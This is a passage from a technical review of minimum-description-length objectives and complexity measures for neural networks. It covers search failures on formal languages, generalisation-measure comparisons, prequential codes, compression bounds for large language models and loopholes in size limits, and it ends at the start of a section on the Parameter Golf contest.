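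Minimising the objective guarantees compression, but not accuracy on new data. The link between the two depends on the assumptions of the Occam-style arguments, and Grünwald and Langford's construction shows that the model with the shortest total description length can predict badly when no model in the class is correct. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will reach the minimum. When Shaw and colleagues tested the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, training from a random start did not find a far shorter solution that they had built by hand.

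## Whether description-length objectives prefer correct solutions, and whether training finds them

A network trained to minimise description length can fit its training data and still fail on new inputs for two reasons. The network with the lowest total description length may implement the wrong rule, in which case better training will not help, or it may be correct but training never finds it.

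A known correct network helps show whether the objective or the search is at fault. If the network that training found has a lower total description length than the correct one, the objective is suspect. If the correct network has the lower total, the search has failed and the objective may still be sound, although a third network with the wrong rule could have a lower total than either. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, turns this into a general test by starting the search at a correct solution and checking whether it stays there or moves to something at least as good. The method needs tasks simple enough for someone to build a correct network, so the evidence comes from small artificial tasks.

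### Early results with recurrent networks

The genetic search that Lan and colleagues described in 2021 had both successes and failures. One success was on the language aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's. From 500 strings, the search found a network whose single hidden unit adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b. Lan and colleagues proved that the network's probabilities are correct to within a millionth for strings of any length.

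They also trained ordinary recurrent networks in 84 configurations, and the best reached 99.8% accuracy on longer strings. A network that always predicted another b, and never the end of the string, would get the same score on that test. The difference between the ordinary network and the counting network is clearer in code length, where the ordinary network needed 0.51 bits per character and the counting network needed 0.26, the best possible.

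With 100 training strings from aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the search found a network with 96.5% accuracy. The fully accurate network it found with 500 strings would have had a lower total description length on the 100 strings too, so the failure was in the search rather than the objective. The search also missed a better network for Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. Dyck-2 requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Lan and colleagues built a network with a stack by hand, and its total on 20,000 training strings was 147,804 bits. The search ended at 148,497 bits, even with twice the usual population. They suggest that a partial stack may be useless, so that no series of small improvements leads to a complete one.

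In 2024 Lan and colleagues tested L1 and L2 penalties on LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates control what their memory keeps. They built one by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ perfectly, then trained others of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its training loss was almost identical to that of the hand-built network, so which of the two scored better depended on the penalty. The trained network scored better under both L1 and L2, but the hand-built one scored better under the fraction code, with about 3,900 bits against 5,900.

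This comparison is not decisive, because the hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 and more to hold its gates fully open or shut, and a correct network with smaller weights might do better under L2. Gradient descent also produces weights with many digits, which take long codes to write as fractions, whatever the network computes. Lan and colleagues plotted each objective along two random directions around the hand-built network and found that the network was at the minimum only under MDL. But almost any small step away from whole-number weights lengthens their fraction code, so an incorrect network with whole-number weights would probably be at such a minimum too.

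### Six languages and four objectives

Abudy and colleagues made a stronger comparison by letting a search choose a network under each objective. For each of six languages, they added a network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones at every step to a starting population of random networks. They then ran a genetic search on 500 training strings. The search could change the wiring, activation functions and weights, and it minimised the code length of the data plus one of three penalties: the network's length in the fraction code (MDL), L1 or L2. A fourth run had no penalty but excluded networks more than three times as long as the correct one, which is a mild limit on complexity.

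They then measured the code length of test strings. The test sets contained every string up to a certain size, weighted by its true probability, so the shortest possible average code length can be calculated from the grammar. For aⁿbⁿ it is 2.94 bits per string. The table gives the percentage by which each selected network's code length exceeded the optimum.

| Language | Example | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
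|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aaabbbccc | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 |() | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 |[] | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | ((1+1)+(1+1)) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | dogs think that dogs sleep | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL came closest to the optimum on every language. (The negative figure is possible because the test strings have a maximum length. A network can gain by giving too little probability to longer ones.)

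Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one kind, shows how L1 can select the wrong network. The correct network takes 113 bits to describe, and the one selected under L1 takes 753. The larger network shortens the code for the training strings by only 56 bits, so the correct network has the better MDL score. But the sum of the absolute weights is only 19 higher in the larger network, so with λ = 1 it has the better L1 score, even though it has partly memorised the training strings.

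Too small a λ is unlikely to explain why L1 and L2 failed to select the correct network on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Arithmetic and Toy English, although Abudy and colleagues list only one random seed and do not report trying several values of λ. In the full results, which Abudy also prints in the thesis, the networks selected on these four languages had both a smaller penalty and a shorter code for the training data than the correct network, so no value of λ could have reversed the ranking. On the two Dyck languages a larger λ could have reversed it, but it would have had to exceed about 3 in the easiest case (L1 on Dyck-1) and 134 in the hardest (L2 on Dyck-2). Another correct network with smaller weights might still have scored better, so the results are strong evidence against L1 and L2 on these tasks, but not proof.

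### When MDL selects an incorrect network

The results for MDL itself need more care. Three of the starting networks, those for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, had come out of earlier searches that minimised description length. It is no surprise that another such search kept networks of the same length. The other three were built by hand, and there the search moved to much shorter networks:

| Language | Correct network | Its training data | Total | MDL's network | Its training data | Total |
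|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 579 bits | 2,122 | 2,701 | 327 bits | 2,130 | 2,457 |
| Arithmetic | 967 bits | 2,581 | 3,548 | 431 bits | 2,581 | 3,012 |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 2,233 | 3,103 | 414 bits | 2,232 | 2,646 |

On Dyck-2, the shorter network takes 252 fewer bits to describe than the correct one, but encoding the data with it takes about 9 more. MDL therefore prefers the shorter network with 500 strings, although it is 2.0% worse than the optimum on test strings. The test strings have at most ten symbols, so the network may do worse on deeper nesting. The extra bits from its mistakes grow with the amount of data, while the 252-bit difference stays fixed. If the mistakes kept adding 9 bits per 500 strings, the correct network would have the lower total from about 14,000 strings onward.

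Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 strings for this language in 2021 so that a larger network could shorten the encoding of the data by more than it lengthened the description of the network. Dyck-2 therefore illustrates both kinds of failure. The objective scores a slightly wrong network better than the correct one when there are 500 strings, and when there are 20,000 the correct network scores better but the search does not find it.

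The Toy English network has a worse fault, because it gave zero probability to a word that can come next, which makes the code length of the test strings infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with a probability of 10^(−10), or about 33 bits for each mistake, so the 2.0% figure depends on that choice. Of the 12 networks selected under L1 and L2, 11 needed the same correction, so the exact sizes of their gaps mean little. But the infinite scores show that nearly all of those networks had ruled out strings in the language.

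### Changing only the weights

Engineers usually apply L1 and L2 to a network whose wiring is fixed. In a second experiment, Abudy and colleagues filled the starting population with copies of the correct network and let the search change only weights and biases. The gaps from the optimum, again in per cent, were:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
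| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| Toy English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

With the architecture fixed, the choice of penalty hardly matters on the simpler languages. Much of MDL's earlier advantage on Dyck-1 must have come from discouraging extra units and connections, which a fixed architecture already prevents. On the three more complex languages, the networks have more weights that can store chance patterns in the training data, and the differences between penalties remain large. On Toy English, L2 was no better than no penalty.

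A third experiment used gradient descent, starting from the correct weights. It covered only aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, because the correct networks for the other languages contain functions with jumps. It also left out MDL, because gradient descent can't minimise the fraction code. On Dyck-1 the gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty and, at λ = 1, to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The weights barely moved, however. Under L1 the sum of their absolute values fell from 20.75 to 20.06. The experiment shows the direction in which the penalties move the weights, but longer training or a smaller λ might have given a different result.

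All of this evidence for MDL comes from genetic searches that began with a correct network in the population. Each search could use 250 processor cores for up to 48 hours, on networks with a few dozen units at most. The experiments are good evidence about which networks score well, but they were not designed to test whether training can find those networks from scratch.

### Parity: a failed search

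Shaw and colleagues tested this with their variational code for transformers, which gradient descent can minimise. The task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s, known as its parity. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. Standard transformers often learn parity for the lengths in their training data but fail on longer strings.

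They first made a transformer that solves the task by construction. Each layer moves one position along the string and flips a stored bit if it finds a 1 there. With 42 layers, it can handle all the test strings. They then trained transformers of the same design from random weights.

| Starting weights | Training | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
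|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |
| Random | Variational code, Adam | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Random | Variational code, plain gradient descent | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Random | Training loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |

Without a model, the labels would take about 100,000 bits, one per string. The hand-built transformer reduces this to 870 bits for weights and labels together. The transformer trained with Adam fits every training example, but its description is 28 times longer than the labels. The one trained with plain gradient descent does even worse and needs more bits for the labels than guessing would.

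Training failed to minimise the objective, which gives the hand-built network a total description length almost 3,000 times shorter than that of any network training found. The experiment does not rule out an incorrect network with an even shorter description. The small difference between 60.4% and 56.4% does not show that the penalty helped, since neither transformer had learned the rule. The hand-built network also does not use the Turing-machine construction behind the theorems of Shaw and colleagues, so the result provides little evidence about how tight those guarantees are.

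### How the learned prior collapses

To find out why training failed, Shaw and colleagues studied a much smaller network that only has to copy four binary digits. It has 16 hidden units and 148 weights and biases, each of which is 20, −10 or 0 in a hand-built solution. The mixture prior has three bell curves here, so there can be a narrow one centred on each value. The solution then takes 99 bits, or about two thirds of a bit per weight or bias.

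The best total from a random start was 337 bits, with 224 for the weights and 112 for the data. Shaw and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, from 1 to 0.0001. At the strongest setting, the weights took only 3 bits and the network got 54% of the digits right, barely better than guessing. Hinton and van Camp's peptide network, which always predicted the average, had failed in the same way. The three weakest settings produced perfect accuracy, but their totals were more than three times that of the hand-built solution.

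The three curves of the learned prior had merged into a single broad one, which increases the number of bits needed to encode precise weights. Under a single bell curve, encoding a zero weight to within a hundredth of the curve's width takes about 5.9 bits. About 80% of the weights in the hand-built solution are zero, so under a prior with a narrow peak at zero, each of them takes only 0.3 bits.

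The collapse probably comes from a circular dependency. Random starting weights are spread around zero, and one broad curve describes them well. A narrow peak helps only when many weights already share a value, but the penalty draws weights to a shared value only if there is already a peak near it, so nothing pushes gradient descent to take either step first.

Shaw and colleagues call the collapse "one potential culprit" and observed it only in the small network. A further difficulty with the transformer was that training fitted the data only if the weights started with very little random noise (a standard deviation of about 0.007). Low noise makes the initial description long, and training then has to shorten it without losing the fit.

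### Attempts to make the objective trainable

Shaw and colleagues propose several remedies: training procedures that discourage the prior from collapsing, schedules that vary the strength of the penalty, and optimisers that take the curvature of the loss into account. Another option is to search directly for a good prefix to the transformer's input, as engineers already search for prompts that improve a language model's answers. In Shaw and colleagues' analysis, a short program stored in such a prefix has a nearly ideal description length if each position can hold only a few possible values. Searching for prefixes would replace a difficult continuous search with a discrete one, which may be just as hard for long programs.

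Abudy suggests either faster hardware and software for genetic search, or a smooth substitute for the fraction code that keeps its preference for short descriptions. Bagrow and Bongard's 2026 penalty on the expected number of open terms is one such substitute, but it ignores the digits of the coefficients, so a network could again store information there without penalty.

Other work from 2026 measures description length without training on it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) does so with a prequential code, which needs no complexity penalty because the sender never transmits the model. Yang and colleagues calculate their upper limit on a network's description length from the training run alone. Both methods assess networks that ordinary training has already produced and don't search for a short description, so neither would have brought the parity transformer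 closer to the 870-bit solution.

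## Which complexity measures track performance on new data

A complexity measure can be useful even if nobody minimises it during training, as long as models with lower values tend to perform better on new data. Researchers usually test this by comparing the measure with the generalisation gap, which is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. If all the models in a comparison fit their training data almost perfectly, the gap is nearly the same as the error on new data. Otherwise, a model can have a small gap because it does badly on both the training data and new data.

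### Parameter count and double descent

The simplest measure is the number of parameters. On the classical view, error on new data first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as it begins to overfit. Error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. With more parameters, it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

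Adding features to a linear regression can make its fit less erratic. With 100 noisy examples and 100 features, normally only one set of weights fits every example exactly, and it may contain huge weights that mostly cancel out. With 1,000 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually gives a much less erratic fit.

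*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) replies that the raw parameter count is the wrong scale. It looks at methods whose prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weight s_i(x) on label i, and calculates

effective parameters = n × average over new inputs of Σ s_i(x)²

A method that always predicts the average of the n training labels gives each label a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example has n effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest labels has n/10. A decision tree with one training example in each leaf also has n. Averaging many different such trees multiplies the raw parameter count but spreads the weights over more labels, so the effective number falls.

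In experiments with trees, boosting (which adds small models one after another to correct earlier errors) and regression on random features, the effective number of parameters did not rise past the point where the second descent begins. Error plotted against this number followed a single U-shaped curve. In these cases, double descent is an argument against measuring complexity by counting parameters, but not against penalising complexity. The calculation does not apply directly to deep networks, because their predictions are not generally weighted sums of this kind.

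### A comparison of forty measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of complexity measures for deep networks. It covered 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven training settings with three values each: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout rate (how often units are randomly switched off during training). Each network trained until its training cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so differences in the gap between training and test performance came almost entirely from performance on new data. Repeated runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

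Jiang and colleagues scored each of about 40 measures by rank correlation. For every pair of networks, a measure gets +1 if the network it rates as more complex has the larger gap between training and test accuracy, and −1 if that network has the smaller gap. The average is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for an uninformative one. A measure can score well by tracking a single setting, such as depth, so they added a controlled score that compares only networks differing in one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. A measure that captured depth but was otherwise random would get 0.36 on the overall score and only 0.11 on the controlled one.

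| Measure | Overall | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Size of the weights (L2) | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm (products of squared weights along each route through the network, added up) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
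| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Networks with more parameters had smaller gaps between training and test performance, mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps. The spectral bound moved in the opposite direction to the gap for all seven settings. This can happen even though the bound comes from a theorem, because a valid upper limit on the gap can rise while the gap falls.

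Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the decay setting had a correlation of 0.74 with the generalisation gap, but the L2 norm of the resulting weights had a correlation of only 0.12. Weight decay evidently helped, but the norm it is supposed to control explained little of the benefit.

Of the measures tested, sharpness best tracked performance on new data. It measures how small a change to the weights can push the training error above 10%. If a network tolerates large changes to its weights, they need few bits in a variational code, so this result favours description length over the size or number of weights.

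### Failures hidden by averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that a good average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 of these measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 versus 3. They trained ten networks for each setting, then counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap between training and test performance. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

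This standard is severe because one bad pair among many is enough for a measure to fail. Some measures had low error on 90% of the pairs, but for changes in depth, many failed on most pairs. Changes in width were hard to judge because the gap changed by more than the random variation between runs in only 328 of 4,000 cases. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data narrows the gap, but some based on the size of the weights grew with the amount of data.

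Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that even the path norm is sensitive to the choice of optimiser and learning rate. They trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, on up to 50,000 pictures of clothing. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. When they lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. These changes barely affected the error on new data.

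A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was more stable under such changes, but it gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the errors on them differed widely. A different PAC-Bayes measure ranked the three datasets correctly by error. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. If one random network in 2^k fits them, the complexity is k bits, which is the KL divergence between the random networks that fit and all random networks. This measure doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it can't explain why one optimiser generalises better than another. Zhang and Louis also calculate it with an approximation that leaves out feature learning.

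### Prequential codes

A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids the problem of describing weights. As in the bits-back scheme, the two parties share the inputs, the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, and only the sender has the labels. They also agree on the seed for any random choices in training, divide the examples into blocks and proceed as follows:

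1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block with a code that treats all classes as equally likely.
2. Both parties train the network on that block. They follow the same procedure, so they arrive at identical weights.
3. The sender encodes the labels of the next block using this network's predictions, and the receiver decodes them with the same network.
4. Both train on all the labels sent so far, then return to step 3 until no labels remain.
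5. Both train on the full dataset and end up with the same final network.

The total length is

Σ over blocks of −log2 (probability that the network trained on earlier blocks gives to this block's labels)

The regret is this total minus the bits that the same labels would take if both parties had the final network from the start.

A sequence of 1,000 coin tosses with 520 heads shows why the regret counts as model complexity. Suppose the sender and receiver both predict heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes one bit. If it is heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The total comes to 1,003.5 bits in whatever order the heads fall, while a code based on the best-fitting bias would need 998.8. The regret is the difference of 4.7 bits, close to the 5 bits that a two-part code uses to state the bias. The sender here never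 states the bias, but needs about as many extra bits while the predictions are still converging on it.

Blier and Ollivier applied this code to deep networks in 2018 and found that it compressed the labels effectively. They argued that the total code length must already include a description of the trained network, because the receiver ends up with that network. It remained unclear how many of the bits described the network.

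### Regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues make this argument precise for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Let θ be the final weights, and let T(θ) be the probability that training would end at θ if someone redrew the labels of the same inputs from their true source. The description length of θ is then −log2 T(θ). Suppose that training has no random element. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew only the inputs and θ would give the actual labels a probability of P(labels)/T(θ), where P is the true distribution. Yang and colleagues assume that the final network gives the training labels at least this much probability. It follows that

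regret ≥ −log2 T(θ) + log2 [P(labels) / Q(labels)]

where Q is the probability that the prequential code gives to the labels. Averaged over datasets, the last term is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights.

The assumption fails if the network underfits, or if its weights nearly determine which labels it was trained on. The second case may be common because, with a fixed seed, changing a single label usually changes the final weights at least slightly, so only one set of labels leads to exactly those weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the assumption directly for real networks.

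They also derive a limit on test error, but it is too loose to rule out any error rate. Their proof counts the information needed to specify how the examples were split between the training and test sets. Because the code can describe any split, including one that puts a network's mistakes in the test set, the limit has to allow for that case. For training without randomness, it allows a test error of 100% whatever the regret. A version for random training also rules out no error rate at the size of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

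Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying depth, weight decay and batch size, and 99 networks on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, measured in either loss or classification error, and on CIFAR-100 the correlations were at least 0.9. On CIFAR-10, an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

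*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines a related quantity that helps to interpret these correlations. The excess description length is the prequential total minus n times the final network's average loss on test data, where n is the number of training examples. The regret subtracts the loss on the training data instead. Therefore

regret / n = excess description length / n + (test loss − training loss)

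The term in brackets is the generalisation gap in loss, so the regret contains the quantity it is meant to predict, and the correlation is partly built in. The regret can be calculated without a separate test set only because the sender encodes each block before the network has trained on it, so each block serves as new data. With Yang and colleagues' block sizes, a network trained on about seven eighths of the images encodes the last eighth. The regret may well be a good gauge of the gap, but the correlation is weak evidence that a short description of the weights makes the gap small. A better test would be whether the excess description length also tracks the gap.

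Regret and excess description length differ when labels are random. If a network memorises 10,000 coin-flip labels, sending them takes about 10,000 bits, since no earlier label helps to predict a later one. The final network's training loss is near zero, so the regret is about 10,000 bits. Nothing stored in the weights helps to predict new coin flips, so a network that keeps its predictions on them near 50% still needs one bit per label, and the excess description length is about zero.

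Excess description length is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a language model something new from fine-tuning that brings out an ability it already had. A low value does not show that a model is good, because the measure is close to zero both when there was nothing to learn and when the network could already do the task before training. A rule that saves one bit on 5% of inputs adds only about 0.05 bits per example, however complicated the rule is. The measure can also be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse.

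### Guarantees for large language models

A generalisation bound holds wherever its assumptions do, even in new settings where correlations between complexity and performance can fail. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Zhou and colleagues used a network's compressed length as the complexity term in such a bound. Lotfi and colleagues tightened it in 2022 by restricting training to a small subspace of the weights and rounding the result. In 2024 they combined the subspace with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to each weight matrix, and separately extended the bound to real-valued losses.

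Bounds of this kind normally need independent examples, and the words of a text are not independent. Early bounds for language models therefore counted each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so these bounds required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. Their own bound keeps each context fixed and asks what the loss would be if the next token were drawn again:

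new loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding

Here C is the model's length in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens (plus a negligible term). V is the vocabulary size, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A typical training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative but loose. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it for the open Pythia models, with weights rounded to four bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it stopped working properly after rounding.

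A fixed number of bits per parameter makes C constant when parameters and data grow in proportion. Finzi and colleagues tested whether larger models store as much information per parameter as smaller ones, estimating the information in a model from its prequential regret. This estimate grew only as about the square root of the number of parameters. However, it was still larger than the four-bit length for the Pythia models, and it is not the length of an actual code for the model.

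*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a code. It describes a network, called the student, that generates candidate texts for its own training. A teacher network, which trains on real text, picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen text a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so it can regenerate the text without the teacher or the real data. Both parties then train the student on that text. Sending each choice takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is small when the two networks' distributions are close.

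For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts web text character by character, trained on 20 characters per parameter, the bound limits the gap to 0.26 nats. With a four-bit code that lost no accuracy, the same formula would give a bound of at least 1.16 nats. These figures are not comparable with the 1.8 nats above, because a vocabulary of 96 characters makes the bound much tighter. Qiu and colleagues tested models with up to a billion parameters and found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, as did larger ensembles. Some of this advantage comes from computation, since a receiver with a larger student does more computation to decode the message.

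The guarantee covers only the student, a distilled copy of the teacher. Nobody sends the messages, because the time needed to find the right candidate grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the code length by drawing text directly from the teacher. This is enough for the bound, which only requires that a short code exist.

These bounds do not show that code length accounts for differences in performance between models. Finzi and colleagues note that the true gap is extremely small when a model sees its data only a few times, so a falling upper bound is weak evidence of how the gap itself varies. The gap is larger when the data is repeated many times. When Qiu and colleagues trained for many epochs on 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one epoch and then worsened, which is consistent with gradual overfitting. But their measure of code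 length can only increase as training continues, even if the model forgets what it learned earlier, so part of the worsening would occur in any long training run.

### When training minimises the measure

Training did not explicitly minimise most of the measures in these comparisons, although weight decay reduced the size of the weights in many of the networks. Dziugaite and colleagues show why this matters using the support vector machine, a classifier with a straight boundary. Its training rule selects the shortest weight vector w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example x with label y = ±1. The nearest example is then at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so a short w means a wide margin, which supports a guarantee on new data. But the predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so dividing w by ten after training makes it 90% shorter without changing any prediction.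 The length of w is therefore informative only because the training rule fixes its scale.

Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks with scale-invariant weights, every run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has an equivalent run with a rapidly growing learning rate and changing decay that computes the same function at every step. Measures based on the size of the weights can differ between the two runs by orders of magnitude.

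The regret also has a loophole. It subtracts the final training loss, so fitting the training data badly can lower it. Three of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks, all small and trained with very strong weight decay, had negative regret and training accuracy below 25%. Minimising the regret directly could produce the same poor fit.

A measure may also correlate with the gap without directly affecting it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting can change both, in which case lowering the measure by other means would not reduce the gap. One test is to add the measure to the loss, but a failure would be hard to interpret. The optimiser may not succeed in minimising the new term, or it may already favour networks with low values, so that the penalty adds nothing. A success is easier to interpret. For example, Zhang and Louis note that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains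 against the worst small change to the weights, typically improves accuracy.

The Occam bound holds for every model in the class at once, so it still applies to a model chosen by minimising code length. But the bound limits only the gap between training error and error on new data. A model that always gives the same answer has a very short description and a tiny gap but can still be useless, like the peptide network of Hinton and van Camp that always predicted the average.

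## How a size limit can be met without a simpler model

To make a prediction, a model needs its parameters, software that interprets them and time to run, and it may also use data already on the machine. A complexity measure usually counts only part of this. Penalising or limiting that part can move complexity to the rest, so that the measured size falls although the system as a whole is no simpler.

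| What the measure counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Parameters, or non-zero weights | The number of digits in each one |
| Steps in a program | The work inside each built-in function |
| Size of the model file | The software that reads the file, and any data it can look up |
| Size of the file and the software | Computation and text available at test time |

(Rescaling the weights to lower an L2 penalty is a different loophole, because it doesn't move complexity anywhere.)

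### Any dataset in one number

Suppose a model has to store the values 17, 42 and 88. It could use three parameters, or just the number 0.174288 if the software that reads it splits the digits into pairs. This reduces the parameter count from three to one, but the amount of information stays the same. Picking one of the million possible six-digit strings takes log2 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, the same as three two-digit values at about 6.64 bits each. A code that counts the bits of precision in each parameter would therefore give both versions the same length.

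Steven Piantadosi showed in *One parameter is always enough* (2018) that a smooth formula with one adjustable number can fit any set of points. Laurent Boué developed the idea in *Real Numbers, Data Science and Chaos* (2019) and used it to reproduce time series, images and sound. The formula is

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the data points, τ is the number of binary digits kept for each, and α is the only parameter. For data values y between 0 and 1, one finds α in three steps:

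1. Convert each y into a fraction of a full turn, φ = arcsin(√y) / 2π.
2. Write the first τ binary digits of every φ one after another, as the digits of a single number Φ.
3. Set α = sin²(2πΦ).

The formula recovers the values by moving the binary point of Φ. Since arcsin √α equals 2πΦ, multiplying it by 2^(xτ) shifts that point xτ places to the right. The digits now to the left of the point represent whole turns, which don't change the sine, and the next τ digits are those of data point x. The error is at most 2π/2^τ, or about 0.025 for τ = 8. With that τ and 50,000 data points, α has about 400,000 binary digits. Beyond the last data point, the output depends on digits unrelated to the data, so the formula can't predict anything.

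### Length penalties in genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves programs, usually trees of built-in functions, variables and constants, by keeping the better ones, altering them at random and swapping branches between them. Researchers soon noticed that the programs kept growing after they had stopped improving, and called this bloat. Much of the extra code does nothing, such as a branch that adds y − y. One possible explanation is that inert code protects the useful parts, because a random change is then less likely to hit them. In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered another: far more long programs than short ones reach any given level of performance, so a search that only maintains performance drifts towards longer programs.

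The usual remedy, parsimony pressure, is a complexity penalty:

score = test cases solved − c × number of nodes in the tree

The right value of c is hard to find. Suppose a useful program solves 90 of 100 cases with 60 nodes, and a single-node program that always answers "yes" solves 50. With c = 1, the useful program scores 30 and the single node scores 49, so the search selects the single node. With c = 0.5, the useful program scores higher, by 60 to 49.5, but the search may never reach it. An early version that solves 55 cases with 15 nodes scores only 47.5, so it may be discarded in favour of the single node before it can improve.

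Terence Soule and James Foster found in 1998 that the poor average results of parsimony pressure came from populations that had failed altogether, while others did well under the same pressure. Poli and Nicholas McPhee later proposed recalculating c in every generation, as the covariance of size and performance divided by the variance of size, which keeps the average size roughly the same. But a node count still ignores the complexity inside each node. A numerical constant counts as one node however many digits it has, and so does a built-in function that sorts a list.

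### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's public contest Parameter Golf had a stricter limit, which covered the code as well as the weights. The aim was to train the best language model that fits in 16 million bytes, with ten minutes of training on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. A copy of the contest's FAQ on Mintlify adds a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation. The official terms set the contest period as 18 March to 30 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that over 1,000 people sent in more than 2,000 submissions, and that the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents.

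The score was the number of bits needed to encode unseen web text, divided by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log2 (probability given to each token) / bytes in the original text

Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. The validation text has about 151 million bytes. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, equivalent to a message of 23.1 megabytes (MB). *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives 1.058, or 20.0 MB, as the best verified score within the deadline. The final leaderboard, published by the organiser in *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), ends slightly lower, at 1.0565, with an entry filed minutes before a later cutoff.

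A two-part code adds the size of the model to the size of the message, whereas the contest set a limit on the model's size. Extra weights carried no penalty up to that limit, and no improvement in the score could justify exceeding it.

### Gains within the rules

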